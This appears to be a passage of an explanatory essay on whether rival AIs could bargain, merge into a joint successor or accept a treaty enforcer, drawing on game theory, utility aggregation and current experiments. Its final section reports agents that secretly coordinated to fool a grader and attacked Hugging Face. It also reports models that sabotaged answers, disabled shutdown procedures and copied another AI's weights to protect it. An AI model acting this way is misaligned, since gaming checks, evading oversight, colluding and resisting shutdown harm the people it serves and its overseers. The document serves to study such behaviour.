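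The AIs might also agree on every fact but disagree about what counts as a fair deal. For example, one plan might give A 70 units and B 40, while another gives each 50, and failure to agree leaves each with 10. An AI that favours the largest total will insist on the first plan, and one that favours equality will insist on the second. Torges explains that an AI may stick to its standard even when refusal means war, because a reputation for accepting bad offers would invite others to make them.

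Torges thinks this danger is greatest when developers build their AIs separately. An AI learns to reach agreements with the kind of partner it meets in training, and an unfamiliar AI may follow different rules. He compares this with experiments on people from different cultures. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum, and if the other refuses, neither gets anything. Average offers were typically 42–48% among Western students, but ranged from 25% to 57% across fifteen small-scale societies. Most studies of games between people from different cultures have also found less cooperation than within one culture. Torges calls this weak evidence, since people may simply distrust strangers.

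Aligning each AI with its developers would not remove these problems. During the Cuban Missile Crisis, the American and Soviet governments would both have regarded nuclear war as a moral catastrophe, yet they came close to starting it. Torges argues that even a superintelligent Kennedy and a superintelligent Khrushchev could not have been sure of avoiding nuclear war.

Some AIs might also have goals that make war less bad for them. If B counted every unit that went to A as half a unit lost to itself, the most it would concede in the worked example would fall from 64 units to about 60.7. Clifton thinks an AI is unlikely to be so spiteful that it would lose nothing by going to war, but milder spite still narrows the range of deals both sides would accept. Training could produce spite by accident, for example by rewarding AIs for beating their opponents rather than for doing well.

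### What better information and enforcement would solve

Advanced AIs might be much better than states at proving what they know and keeping their promises. Clifton suggests that an AI could copy itself and let others inspect the copy until they understood its commitments. If an AI had a weakness it could not safely reveal, both sides could let their copies inspect each other and report back only what the negotiators needed to know. An AI might also reveal a secret on condition that the other side first committed not to exploit it, an arrangement Japan could not have made with Russia before showing it its war plans.

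More capable AIs might also disagree less than human leaders about who would win a war, because they might reason better. If private information about military strength were often the main cause of these disagreements, rational leaders facing an adversary who would not back down should have concluded that they were less likely to win than they had thought. Fearon knew of no clear case in which leaders did so. Human disagreements about who would win may therefore owe more to poor reasoning than to hidden facts.

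AIs could become able to start a destructive war before they can inspect one another or design trustworthy successors. An AI that stopped to make itself more transparent might fall behind a rival that didn't. Clifton also warns that some AIs may be so complex that predicting how willing they are to fight would require a computationally demanding simulation. Partial progress on inspection and trustworthy design could even make matters worse, since an AI that can prove it will carry out a threat has more reason to make one.

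Even with perfect transparency and enforcement, AIs could still make incompatible demands. In *Taboo “equilibrium”*, Anthony DiGiovanni explains why an AI might not want to avoid a clash by reading the other's commitments before choosing its own. Suppose two AIs, Alice and Bob, bargain through programs they cannot change once chosen. Alice has an incentive to make her program demand more if Bob looks at it first, because looking suggests that he is ready to adapt to her demands. Suppose Bob would be sure to get 30 units out of 100 if he looked. If he commits to demanding 50 without looking, he gets 50 if their demands are compatible and 10 if they aren't. He should commit without looking if he thinks the chance of compatibility is above one-half.

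Bob could instead choose a program that lowers its demand whenever their demands clash, but Alice could then write hers to demand more from programs of that kind. Two AIs that made decisions exactly alike might count on each other to choose the same fair demand. DiGiovanni doubts that all capable AIs would be that similar, even if they accepted the same theory of rational choice. He claims only that the ability to make binding commitments doesn't guarantee that AIs will avoid such clashes, not that the clashes are inevitable.

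It may be easier to limit the damage from a clash than to prevent one. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* defines a safe Pareto improvement as a change in how agents bargain that makes them all better off, whatever their original strategies. For instance, two AIs might agree that if their demands clash, they will simulate a war and accept the result instead of fighting. Each would still bargain as though the war were real, so the change would give neither an advantage. *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining*, a summary of a 2024 paper by DiGiovanni and colleagues, describes strategies that sufficiently transparent agents could plausibly have their own reasons to adopt. If all of them did, each would be guaranteed at least as much as it would get from the trade it liked least. But an AI that had already committed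 to an incompatible strategy might be unable to take part.

AIs could also try to agree on a procedure for resolving clashes. Torges points out that each procedure will favour one side, so they must bargain over which to use, and then perhaps over how to choose. He thinks developers may find it easier to agree than their AIs would later, because the developers know less about who would gain from a given rule and can concentrate on avoiding disaster. Building one joint system would prevent conflict between separate ones, but the developers would still have to agree on its goals.

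### From binding agreement to full merger

Rational AIs may therefore fail to unite even when all of them would gain. But if they can agree on terms, they have a strong reason to make the agreement binding whenever power is shifting or a surprise attack would benefit the attacker. War in the worked example wastes 10 units, so any arrangement that reliably binds A and B and uses up less than 10 units can leave both better off than fighting. A treaty with a joint enforcer might use up 4 units and a full merger 2, and either would be enough to stop A from attacking. Clifton describes the value handshake itself as building a successor whose goal is to act according to a treaty. Such a successor could give A its 59 units without combining the two AIs' goals.

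Full merger requires the further premise that merging is the best way to bind the parties, after counting everything they would give up. Dai's claim that AIs can check a new mind more easily than an existing one would support this premise, since a federation has to keep watching its members. But A and B would choose the treaty if together they valued their separate existence at more than the 2 units a merger would save. They would also choose it if they saw even a 3% chance that the merged AI would pursue neither of their goals, because they would then lose about 3 units on average by merging.

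## How could separate AIs be bound into one decision-maker?

Two AIs could bind themselves together by rewriting their own goals to match, building a joint successor and handing it their resources, or staying separate under an enforcer that polices a treaty between them. The first two options require a rule for combining the two AIs' goals.

### Combining utility functions

The usual rule is to maximise Dai's weighted average of the two utility functions,

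w·u_A + (1 − w)·u_B,

where w is the weight on A's goal.

The main argument for this rule comes from welfare economics. Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal welfare, individualistic ethics, and interpersonal comparisons of utility*, considered how a society should choose on behalf of its members. He assumed that society and each of its members rank gambles by expected utility, the average utility of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities, and that everyone uses the same probabilities. He also assumed that if every member is indifferent between two gambles, society is too. *Harsanyi Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, a guide to his work, calls this condition the indifference version of ex-ante Pareto. Together, these assumptions imply that society's utility function must be a weighted sum of its members' utility functions.

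A small example shows the idea behind the proof. Suppose a merged AI has three possible plans. Plan 1 gives A a utility of 1 and B a utility of 0, plan 2 does the reverse, and plan 3 gives each of them 0.5. A and B are both indifferent between plan 3 and a fair coin toss between the other two, since each expects 0.5 either way. The merged AI must therefore also be indifferent. If it multiplied the two utilities instead of adding them, it would score plan 3 at 0.25 and the other plans at 0, so it would prefer plan 3 to the coin toss even though neither A nor B does.

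The theorem leaves the weights open, and a weight is not the same thing as a share. Suppose A and B have 100 units of matter to divide, they set w at 0.6, and each one's utility is the square root of the amount its goal receives. Each extra unit is then worth less than the one before. The merged AI gives matter to A's goal until another unit would add just as much to the total if it went to B's. If x is A's amount, this happens when

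0.6/√x = 0.4/√(100 − x),

which gives A's goal about 69 units and B's about 31.

Now suppose that both utilities are linear, so that the hundredth unit is worth as much as the first. The merged AI maximises 0.6x + 0.4(100 − x), or 40 + 0.2x, which is highest when x is 100. A's goal gets everything, so B refuses to merge.

| Weight on A's goal | Division with square-root utilities | Division with linear utilities |
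|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | A 31, B 69 | A 0, B 100 |
| 0.5 | A 50, B 50 | Every division scores the same |
| 0.55 | A 60, B 40 | A 100, B 0 |
| 0.6 | A 69, B 31 | A 100, B 0 |

With diminishing returns, A and B can find a weight for any division they want. With linear utilities, any weight other than exactly 0.5 gives everything to one of them. They could set the weight at 0.5 and add a tie-breaking rule that gives A 60 units, but the slightest change would break the tie, and the rule would no longer apply. For example, if someone found a way to make 1% more paperclips from each unit of matter, the merged AI would turn everything into paperclips. In the square-root case with a weight of 0.6, even doubling what each unit contributes to A's goal would only raise A's amount from 69 units to 82.

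One suggestion from LessWrong is for the AIs to bargain over a lottery between weights, and then draw one. If there were a 60% chance of a weight above 0.5, which favors A, and a 40% chance of a weight below it, which favors B, A would expect 60 units and B 40. AIs with linear utilities would value this the same as a guaranteed 60–40 split. But as with the coin toss between the paperclip and staple AIs, the draw would have to come first and bind the loser.

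The parties must also agree on a scale for measuring utility. If B multiplied its utility function by 10, its preferences would stay the same, but its amount in the square-root example would rise from 31 units to 98. Mononen's *Observable Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* recounts that several economists have criticised Harsanyi's theorem on these grounds, because nobody can separate the weights from the utilities they multiply. Agreeing on a weight of 0.6 alone would therefore settle nothing. A and B would have to bargain over actual results, then work back to a scale and a weight that produced them.

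### When the parties hold different beliefs

Harsanyi's result also depends on everyone using the same probabilities. Zuber (2015) tried to extend it to a wide class of preferences under uncertainty, and found this impossible unless everyone maximises expected utility and shares the same beliefs. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler avoided the impossibility by changing the Pareto condition to one under which society averages its members' beliefs as well as their utilities.

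Dai specified the same kind of averaging for the merged AI's beliefs in a note at the end of his July 2008 message. In his later example of two AIs and a locked safe, however, averaging the beliefs keeps the safe shut.

Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, found a rule that keeps the beliefs separate. He considered two parties choosing a policy for a machine, which fixes what it will do after any series of observations. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy would be better for one party without being worse for the other, with each judging by its own beliefs. Critch proved that every such policy maximises

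w·E_A[u_A] + (1 − w)·E_B[u_B]

for some starting weight w, where E_A is an expectation calculated from A's beliefs and E_B is one calculated from B's.

This has a surprising consequence once the machine starts observing the world. After each observation, it must multiply each party's weight by the probability which that party had given to what happened. Suppose the weights start out equal, A thinks there is a 90% chance of rain tomorrow, and B thinks there is a 10% chance. If it rains, A's new weight is

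(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9,

and B's is 0.1. If it stays dry, the weights are the other way round. The calculation has the same form as Bayes' rule for updating beliefs, but it changes whose goals the machine serves. If A and B make the same forecasts for the next two days and it rains on both, A's weight rises to 0.988 and then to 0.999.

Both parties would accept this in advance because each expects to be right. In Critch's example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake. Each values a whole cake at 30 and half a cake at 20. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will look red to the robot, while Bob is 90% sure it will look green. If the robot gives the whole cake to Alice when it looks red and to Bob when it looks green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, more than the 20 each would get from sharing it. No fixed weights can produce this policy. The robot would always give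 Bob the cake if Alice's weight were below one-third, always halve it if her weight were between one-third and two-thirds, and always give it to Alice if her weight were above two-thirds.

The same approach would open the safe. The merged AI could try each combination once and promise the contents to the party whose combination worked. Each party would then expect to get as much as it would by trying alone.

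A merger between equals might therefore end up serving one of them almost exclusively, without anyone breaking the agreement. An AI that wants to keep some influence could ask for a different policy, but a strict expected-utility maximiser that is confident in its forecasts will see the shifting weights as a good bet.

A commenter on *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost* brought up Critch's result. Dai suggested that AIs might use decision procedures that already allow for merging, and that the result might not apply to those procedures. He added that he had not thought about this much.

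Critch assumes the two parties know each other's beliefs and still disagree. This is unrealistic if B has seen evidence that A has not. A should then want to learn what B knows before betting against B, and might give up some weight in exchange for the information.

Pareto optimality also doesn't guarantee that both parties will want to sign. A machine that served A and ignored B would be Pareto optimal, because any improvement for B would make A worse off. B will accept only a policy that beats its disagreement point, which is what it gets without an agreement. As Critch points out, this gives B a reason to exaggerate how well it would do alone. B might also exaggerate how much the machine's decisions matter to it, to try to get more weight.

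### AIs without an explicit utility function

Today's leading AIs are neural networks, which contain no obvious utility function to put into these formulas. Another commenter on Dai's 2019 post argued that this might remain true of much more advanced AIs. Even if such an AI behaved as though it were maximising a utility function, the function might be hard to extract from the network.

Dai replied that the AIs wouldn't need to write their utility functions down. They could isolate the parts of their networks that encode their goals and optimise for a weighted average of those parts' outputs. He accepted that they would probably still have to look inside those parts to agree on the weights. The outputs of two unrelated networks might be on different scales, and as the example of multiplying by 10 shows, a difference in scale can matter more than the weight.

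It may be impossible to isolate an AI's goals from the rest of its network. In that case, Dai expected other AIs with separable goals and nearly the same intelligence to appear and win out because they could merge. More generally, he argued that AI designers will be able to explore many more kinds of mind than biological evolution did, and that some of these are bound to be much better at coordinating than people are.

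A critic answered that cooperation doesn't always give a competitive advantage, since an organism can do even better by taking the benefits of cooperation without contributing. Dai said he meant cooperation with a mechanism to ensure it was mutual. That answers the free-rider objection but assumes such a mechanism exists, which is much of what the sceptics doubt. The competition he describes would also take time, and the first powerful AIs might have to settle their relations before it produced minds that are easy to merge.

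Two AIs could also merge without utility functions. They might negotiate a description of what a successor should value, then train the successor until both were satisfied, somewhat as two parents with different values raise a child. Harsanyi's theorem would then be of little use in choosing a compromise.

### Rewriting goals and reading code

If A and B each adopt the combined goal, they keep their hardware and their separate existence but give up the goals they started with. They have to reveal their goals and beliefs to agree on the combined goal, and then enough of their inner workings to prove that they have adopted it. Each AI can back out until it changes its own goals. After that, it could still physically leave but would not want to.

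Going first is therefore dangerous. If A changes before B does, A starts to care about B's goal while B still doesn't care about A's, and B can then refuse to change. A will want proof of what B is running and will want to know that B has no unmodified copy elsewhere.

Game theorists have studied programs that read each other's code before they act. The usual test is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each player gains more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. A program can cooperate safely if it does so only with exact copies of itself, but this doesn't help AIs with different designs. Researchers have also constructed programs that cooperate with some programs unlike themselves, by proving facts about how the other will behave, and that never cooperate with a defector.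 But these programs are simple enough for logicians to analyse completely.

Cruder methods are easier to fool. In AXRP's *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (2026), host Daniel Filan recalled a tournament in which many of the programs searched their opponent's code for a string of characters that meant "I will cooperate with you", then cooperated if they found it and defected otherwise. Filan doubted that this quite made sense, though he thought such tricks could be better than nothing for a program that can't do much computation on its opponent's code. A hostile program might be able to include the string and defect anyway.

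Code is useful evidence only if the other AI is really running it. *How could AIs see each other's source code?*, a question posted on LessWrong, asks how a running system could prove this, or prove what it will run in the future. One reply says an AI could learn this by observation, like any other fact about the world, for instance by attaching instruments to the other's processor and copying its memory. This might establish what one machine is running now, but it wouldn't rule out a second machine or a later change of program.

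Even the right code may not reveal an AI's goals. A neural network's file is mostly a very long list of numbers, and one sceptic compared reading it to looking at another person's MRI scans in order to cooperate with them. People would need far better methods for interpreting neural networks to read goals from it, and AIs might too. *Self-modification as a game theory problem*, another LessWrong post, adds that one agent can't fully understand another that is as powerful and complex as itself. A could instead run a copy of B in simulated situations and watch what it does, but the copy might recognise the test and behave well until it was over.

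### Building a joint successor

As Dai argued, building a new AI together would avoid much of this difficulty. A participant in the discussion below *Self-modification as a game theory problem* described how they might do it:

1. A and B negotiate a design, using any means of communication.
2. They build the new AI at a site that both of them monitor.
3. They gradually transfer all their resources to it.
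4. Both shut down, and the new AI pursues their combined goals.

If the two AIs design the process so that any deviation by one side helps the other, neither has to prove that it is rational or well-intentioned.

The prisoner's dilemma shows how this could work. Suppose A and B agree on a program for the new AI, and each then decides whether to let it choose on its behalf. If both hand over their moves, the program cooperates for both. If only one does, the program defects on that one's behalf. So if A joins, B gets 3 by joining too, but at most 1 by holding back, because it would face a defector. B therefore does better by joining, whatever its character. A real successor might have a similar rule. If B failed to make its transfer, the successor would act exactly as A would have acted.

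As two AIs hand their hardware over to a successor, they gradually lose the ability to back out. Suppose A and B each start with 100 units of hardware and transfer equal amounts, and that an AI's strength is proportional to the hardware it controls. The successor becomes stronger than either of them alone once each has transferred more than a third of its hardware, and stronger than both together once each has transferred more than half. Transferring one unit at a time limits what an honest party can lose if the other stops early, but both should expect the successor to be able to take the rest long before the transfer is complete.

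A and B give up far more in this design than in a trade, including their separate existence. The procedure doesn't require them to prove good intentions, but another participant in the same discussion objected that it requires full disclosure first. Each party has to show that the new AI will control everything that matters, and a party that keeps a weapon or a data centre secret can't show this.

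B could promise A a larger share if A's secret advantage turned out to be real. But A reveals information just by saying it has one, and the secret might be a way to cheat on such promises. If A thinks its hidden advantage would keep its losses in a war low enough, it may prefer to fight rather than disclose it.

*Infrastructure for Trading with Partially Misaligned AIs* proposes a partial remedy for deals between developers and an AI, and two AIs might use something similar. Each side would send a trusted delegate into a sealed "negotiation box", where the delegates could discuss secrets that neither side would otherwise risk revealing. This could protect a secret during the talks, but it would not help one AI discover a secret that the other had kept from its own delegate.

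Hidden copies and resources are therefore a more serious problem for a joint successor than hidden motives. In the prisoner's dilemma above, each player had only one move to hand over. If B secretly had a second move, it could join the agreement and still defect. An AI may also be able to copy itself to computers almost anywhere, which would make it harder to punish for breaking a contract than a person, who has only one body.

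Inspectors have solved a version of this problem. *If you can't trust, then verify* describes how American inspectors spent two decades outside a Russian missile factory, x-raying every container large enough to hold a banned missile, while Russian inspectors did the same in Utah. Doing this for computers could be tricky, according to the post. Inspectors can look for the buildings and electricity that large data centres need, but a stored copy of an AI could be small enough to fit in almost any container.

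Inspection doesn't have to be perfect to deter cheating. Suppose B expects 40 units from an honest merger, could gain 10 more by keeping a hidden reserve, and would get nothing if the successor found it. At a 20% chance of discovery, hiding the reserve yields 50 × 0.8 = 40 units on average, the same as honesty, and at any higher chance it yields less. A small reserve might also do B little good against a successor that controlled nearly all the hardware. The danger is much greater if a few hidden machines could cause enormous damage, because B might then threaten the successor or destroy it before it could punish B.

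A and B might also fear their own successor. Salib (2026), in *AI will not want to self-improve*, argues that AIs able to improve themselves will have much the same reasons as people to fear more capable systems. He allows for exceptions, such as AIs that have solved the alignment problem or fail to recognise the danger. His argument applies less strongly to a successor no more intelligent than its makers, but that successor would still control everything they had owned.

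The parties may only be able to fully understand a successor that is weaker than they are. *Self-modification as a game theory problem* connects this limit to the Löbian obstacle, a difficulty in mathematical logic that an agent faces when it tries to prove that an equally powerful successor will reason reliably. AIs don't have to demand a proof, just as people don't when they hire a manager. They could accept a small chance of failure if war or endless bargaining would be worse for them.

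Gatlen's *AI 2027 Response* extends the worry about successors to relations between rivals. It responds to *AI 2027*, a scenario in which an American AI called Agent-5 reaches a deal with the AI of DeepCent, a Chinese company. Gatlen finds the deal implausible because one side is much stronger and the negotiations would be difficult. Evenly matched AIs would not have the first problem, but they would still have to agree on the successor's design, and each might suspect the other of hiding something in it.

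### An enforcer over separate parties

A treaty with an enforcer leaves A and B with their own goals and most of their property. They don't need to combine their utility functions, or even have them. They have to reveal whatever the treaty regulates, such as weapons and large computing centres, and they can no longer break its rules without punishment. The enforcer's goals may be easier to specify than a joint successor's, because it has to recognise violations such as banned weapons but doesn't have to weigh A's goals against B's.

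In the fictional scenario *What happens when superhuman AIs compete for control* (2026), an AI called Consensus-1 enforces a treaty while rival AIs continue to exist. One reader discussing the scenario expected two of the rivals, Agent-4 and Deep-2, to build their own chip factories when people or Consensus-1 allowed it. The rivals can still pursue different goals, but they need the enforcer's permission to grow.

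The stronger the enforcer, the more firmly such a treaty binds its members. Suppose five AIs have 20 units of force each, and each permanently gives the same amount to the enforcer. The enforcer becomes stronger than any one member once each has given more than about 3.3 units. It can defeat three rebels acting together once every member has given more than 7.5 units, four at more than about 8.9, and all five at more than 10.

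The five could choose to contribute 9 units each. No group of four could break away, but all five together could still dismantle the enforcer if it malfunctioned. A joint successor offers no such safeguard after a complete handover, since nobody else has any force left. The five would lose this safeguard if the enforcer could build more weapons on its own, so they would have to limit its growth as well as theirs.

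The parties might build compliance into the agents that work for them instead of creating a separate police force. *Treaty-Following AI* proposes that states use AI agents that follow their instructions unless that would breach a particular treaty. Such an agent might refuse to help its own government build a banned weapon. The government could still leave the treaty by retraining the agent or replacing it with one that obeys every order, unless the other parties could check which agents it used and stop it from switching. The same applies to an AI that delegates its work to other AIs.

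The article also warns that states and their "lawless" AI agents might exploit legal loopholes. Suppose a treaty bans weapons in orbit, and one party builds a huge mirror there that can burn cities. An enforcer that followed the exact wording might have to permit the mirror, while one that followed the treaty's purpose could forbid it. The parties would probably want the enforcer to have some of this discretion, because they can't list every future invention in advance. But the enforcer would then decide for them whether each new invention is allowed, and with enough discretion, it could control what they build almost as completely as a joint successor would.

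## What have present AI systems shown about coordinating with each other?

The argument for merging assumes that AIs with different goals can make commitments and keep them even when they would gain by breaking them. An experiment could test this. Two AIs from different companies would each promise the other 10 hours of computing time, with one delivering a day before the other. The second AI could then gain 10 hours by breaking its promise. If it delivered anyway because of something the two had set up beforehand, they would have made a binding commitment on a small scale. If it delivered only because its developer had trained it to help everyone, we would learn little about AIs with different goals.

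Cooperation among copies of one model is weaker evidence about whether rival AIs could unite. Copies have the same habits and often the same aim, so they may have nothing to bargain over. Their cooperation is more relevant to copy clans.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents to test how well its models could exploit software flaws. Agents are running copies of a model that can use tools and work unsupervised. Each had its own task and was supposed to have no contact with the others. About 1,200 of them found a way to leave one another messages through a shared internal service, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and broke into parts of its systems.

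OpenAI then let in outside investigators for six days. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reports more than 70,000 messages and files within a week. Nobody had told the agents to set up a message board. Many of them had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended, and they wanted to fool the program that would grade them. OpenAI's own technical report is consistent with this, since no model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

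The agents soon divided up the work. One of them sent roughly a tenth of all assignments while it was active, and in a random sample of 30 agents, 9 had received work that originated with it. The agents also developed rules about who owned a shared file and who could veto changes to it. When one file disappeared and its owner stopped responding, a teammate looked up how long others had waited in a similar situation, announced a countdown, and restored the file from its own copy. The owner later returned and thanked the teammate.

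These rules did not always work. One agent gave others about forty seconds to veto a riskier plan, then went ahead when nobody replied. After another agent accidentally impersonated a colleague, some began signing their messages cryptographically. At least 19 agents published keys, and they sent 429 signed messages. However, METR found one agent that seems to have trusted a signature without checking it.

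METR noticed hardly any free-riding and only a few explicit trades. Most agents shared their discoveries freely, and some risked their own tasks to run experiments for the group. One of these agents promised to run an experiment that would almost certainly make it fail its task, then tried to delay by two hours. Another agent urged it to keep its promise, arguing that it had already spoiled its own chances and that the results could help hundreds of others. The first agent seems to have decided to go ahead, although METR did not establish that it ran the experiment. This was not quite a test of whether agents keep their promises, because if the agent really had no chance left, it had almost nothing to lose by keeping this one.

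An agent with more to lose proposed another kind of risky experiment, which several others carried out. It prepared a more ambitious version of its own but deleted it minutes before submitting its task, because it judged that the risk to itself outweighed the benefit.

METR also used an AI to classify why 100 agents joined the attack during the hour when the most agents joined. An agent could be assigned more than one reason.

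| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learn about the grading program or gain access to it | 97 |
| Find solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Obtain shared infrastructure or passwords | 66 |
| Explore opportunistically | 44 |
| Follow another agent's assignment | 25 |
| Reset the software they were attacking | 25 |
| Help other agents | 21 |

METR did not check these classifications in detail, but they suggest that most of the agents expected to benefit from the attack themselves.

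The incident is strong evidence that AIs can begin to coordinate on a large scale without anyone planning it, even when their developer intends to keep them apart. It is much weaker evidence about whether rivals would unite. About 95% of the agents were copies of one unreleased OpenAI model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model. METR suggests that this similarity may explain why agents understood very terse messages with almost no context. The agents also had nothing to divide, because if one found a general way to fool the grader, all the others could use it too. A paperclip AI and a staple AI, by contrast, want the same matter for different purposes.

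Training may explain some of the cooperation. OpenAI trains its models to work together through an official tool. It found that some agents had learned during training to improvise other channels when the tool was switched off, and that training then reinforced the habit. In one training run it examined, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant, but more serious cases, such as agents sharing data they were not meant to share, rose sharply. METR mentions that other companies' agents have also set up improvised message boards. A habit of helping similar agents might not extend to an AI with a different developer and a conflicting goal.

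A shared mistake also gave the agents a common goal. Within hours, they had worked out how to produce correct answers, but they believed the grader would check how they had obtained them. OpenAI had not switched on any such check, so they could have submitted the answers for full marks. Instead, hundreds of agents spent days looking for a way to defeat the check, and they never found a general one in the period METR studied.

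The records were so long that METR's investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of them, and they warn that its summaries may exaggerate how impressive and well coordinated the agents were.

### Games between programs that read each other's code

In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) gave language model agents conflicting interests and a way to make commitments. Each agent writes a program that reads its opponent's code and then plays on the agent's behalf.

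They first tested whether models understand such programs. They asked twelve models whether each of 239 programs that people had written for a repeated prisoner's dilemma would cooperate for ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperated. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the programs' names were hidden and 84% when nearly every name in the code was scrambled. Mistral Small was right 40% of the time on the original programs, which is worse than chance, but 80% when told to reason step by step.

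Even 88% accuracy means misjudging about 29 of the 239 programs. That may be good enough for a ten-round game, but it would be a poor basis for an AI to hand over all its hardware. Newer models may well do better, since o4-mini dates from early 2025. The test was also fairly easy in one respect, because models only had to predict how a program would treat an unconditional cooperator. An AI considering a merger would need to know how its partner would behave once cheating became profitable.

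Every player in the games was a copy of Kimi-K2, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, but the copies had different instructions. Some were told to maximise their own score by any means, some to maximise it without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and some to use deception where it helped. Each pair of types played ten series of ten rounds. In each round, the agents' programs made ten moves against each other, and the agents could then rewrite them.

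They played the prisoner's dilemma and the Coin Game, in which two players move around a grid collecting coins. A player gains one point for picking up a coin of its own colour and loses two when its opponent picks up a coin of that colour.

The honest agents lost a moderate amount to the other two types, and the deceptive agents did not do substantially better than their opponents. The programs examined their opponents' code most in the first round and much less afterwards. Agents mainly responded to their opponents' earlier moves, and in the prisoner's dilemma they settled on simple strategies similar to tit for tat, which copies the opponent's last move. Much of the cooperation therefore seems to have come from repeated play, which works without access to anyone's code, but two AIs deciding whether to merge would get only one round.

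Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then calculated which types would spread if success bred imitation. They assumed that a type's share of the population changes at a rate of

share × (the type's average score − the population's average score).

In the Coin Game, the agents that simply maximised their score replaced the other two types, whatever the starting mixture. In the prisoner's dilemma, honest and deceptive populations were both stable, and the starting mixture determined which one emerged.

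Theory gives a reason to expect such mixed results. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) explains that programs that can read each other's code can sustain any feasible outcome that gives each player at least what it could guarantee itself. Full cooperation is one such outcome, but many others are worse for everyone. In an earlier experiment by Hutter, which Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner cite, agents that learned by trial and error did not settle on cooperation even though they could see each other's strategies.

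These agents were instructed to pursue different goals, but they shared a base model. Their commitments were also brief. A program bound its author for ten moves, after which the author could replace it with one that defected.

Mathematical proof might make such commitments easier to trust. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) gives machine-checked proofs of how every pair of programs in a set of eight would play. An AI agent built on Anthropic's Claude models produced some of the proofs. Some of the programs are very simple, such as one that always defects, and proofs of this kind are still far from establishing a neural network's goals.

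### Models that protect other models

In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, researchers at two University of California campuses tested eight models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.1. They told each model about its past interactions with another AI, then gave it a task that conflicted with that AI's survival. *I’m Sorry Hal, I Can’t Say That* (Toback, 2026) describes one version, in which a fictional company, OpenBrain, instructed Gemini 3 Pro to decommission a server.

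All eight models sometimes protected the other AI without being asked. They put deliberate errors in their answers, disabled shutdown procedures, pretended to comply, or tried to copy the other AI's parameters to safety. The highest rate was 99%. Models protected an AI more often if it had been cooperative, but sometimes protected uncooperative ones too.

AIs protecting each other would be a problem for any plan that relies on AIs to report or shut down other AIs. But the models were not making a deal, because the protected AI promised nothing in return and its protector disobeyed a user without giving up anything it wanted for itself. Two AIs that refuse to delete each other could still be unable to agree on how to divide a planet's resources.

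The reason for the behaviour is also uncertain. According to Fortune (2026), models may be imitating the way people protect one another, and the researchers also suggested a general aversion to harming other agents or "something resembling AI solidarity". An AI that dislikes harming any agent would presumably protect people as well, while solidarity among AIs could lead it to side with them against people. Repeating the experiment with a person in place of the threatened AI would be one way to distinguish these explanations.

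### Merging the parameters of neural networks

Engineers already do something they call model merging. A neural network's behaviour depends on its parameters, a long list of numbers that training adjusts. If an engineer trains one copy of a model on computer code and another on medical texts, averaging the two lists can produce a single network with much of both skills. If the lists are θ_A and θ_B, the new list is

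θ = w·θ_A + (1 − w)·θ_B,

where the engineer chooses w, usually by trying several values and testing the results.

This looks like Dai's formula for combining two utility functions, but it averages the networks' parameters instead. It works best on networks that started as copies of the same model, because each parameter still does roughly the same job in both. Suppose two tiny networks each compute the size of a number, ignoring its sign. Each has one unit that responds to positive numbers and another that responds to negative numbers, but the two units are in opposite positions. The first network multiplies its input by 1 in the first unit and by −1 in the second, and the other network does the reverse. If we average them, both units multiply by 0, so the merged network outputs 0 for every input, even though both original networks gave the right answer.

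AIs from different developers usually differ in size and structure as well, so there may be no matching parameters to average.

Even when merging works, a network's share of the parameter average needn't match its goal's share in the merged network. Suppose the values a network places on paperclips and on staples are each the product of two separate parameters. In network A, both paperclip parameters are 2 and both staple parameters are 0, and in network B these are reversed. A 60–40 average in A's favour makes each paperclip parameter 1.2 and each staple parameter 0.8, so the merged network values paperclips at 1.44 and staples at 0.64. Paperclips therefore get about 69% of the total value instead of 60%. If each value were the product of ten such parameters, the ratio of paperclips to staples would be about 58 to 1.

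More importantly, neither network takes part in a negotiation. The engineer picks the networks and the weight w, and neither network can reject the result in favour of its disagreement point. Model merging is evidence that people can combine the skills of related networks with little computation. Two closely related AIs would have to reach a bargain first, but they might then use merging to carry it out, adjusting w until the new network behaved as agreed in tests.

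### Would people see a union coming?

None of this amounts to several AIs acting as one agent, but the technology is changing quickly, and people disagree about what today's limits imply. Matthew Barnett, who writes about the economics and risks of AI, accepts that some AIs will eventually coordinate much better than people do. In an online discussion, he argued that this ability will grow gradually, at different rates in different AIs, and will not follow automatically from greater intelligence. He expects people to hand over control of the world while AIs are still only modestly better than humans at coordinating. If he is right, people would not face a perfectly coordinated coalition of AIs while humans were still in charge.

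A critic replied that gradual growth doesn't prevent sufficiently advanced AIs from acting like a single agent. The critic argued that the ability to coordinate could start out limited and still become very great, and that the failings of current AIs are weak evidence about future ones. Barnett answered that if the ability grows gradually, power will also become concentrated gradually. People could then predict the process, notice harm before it became extreme, and pull back if the downsides of further coordination seemed too great.

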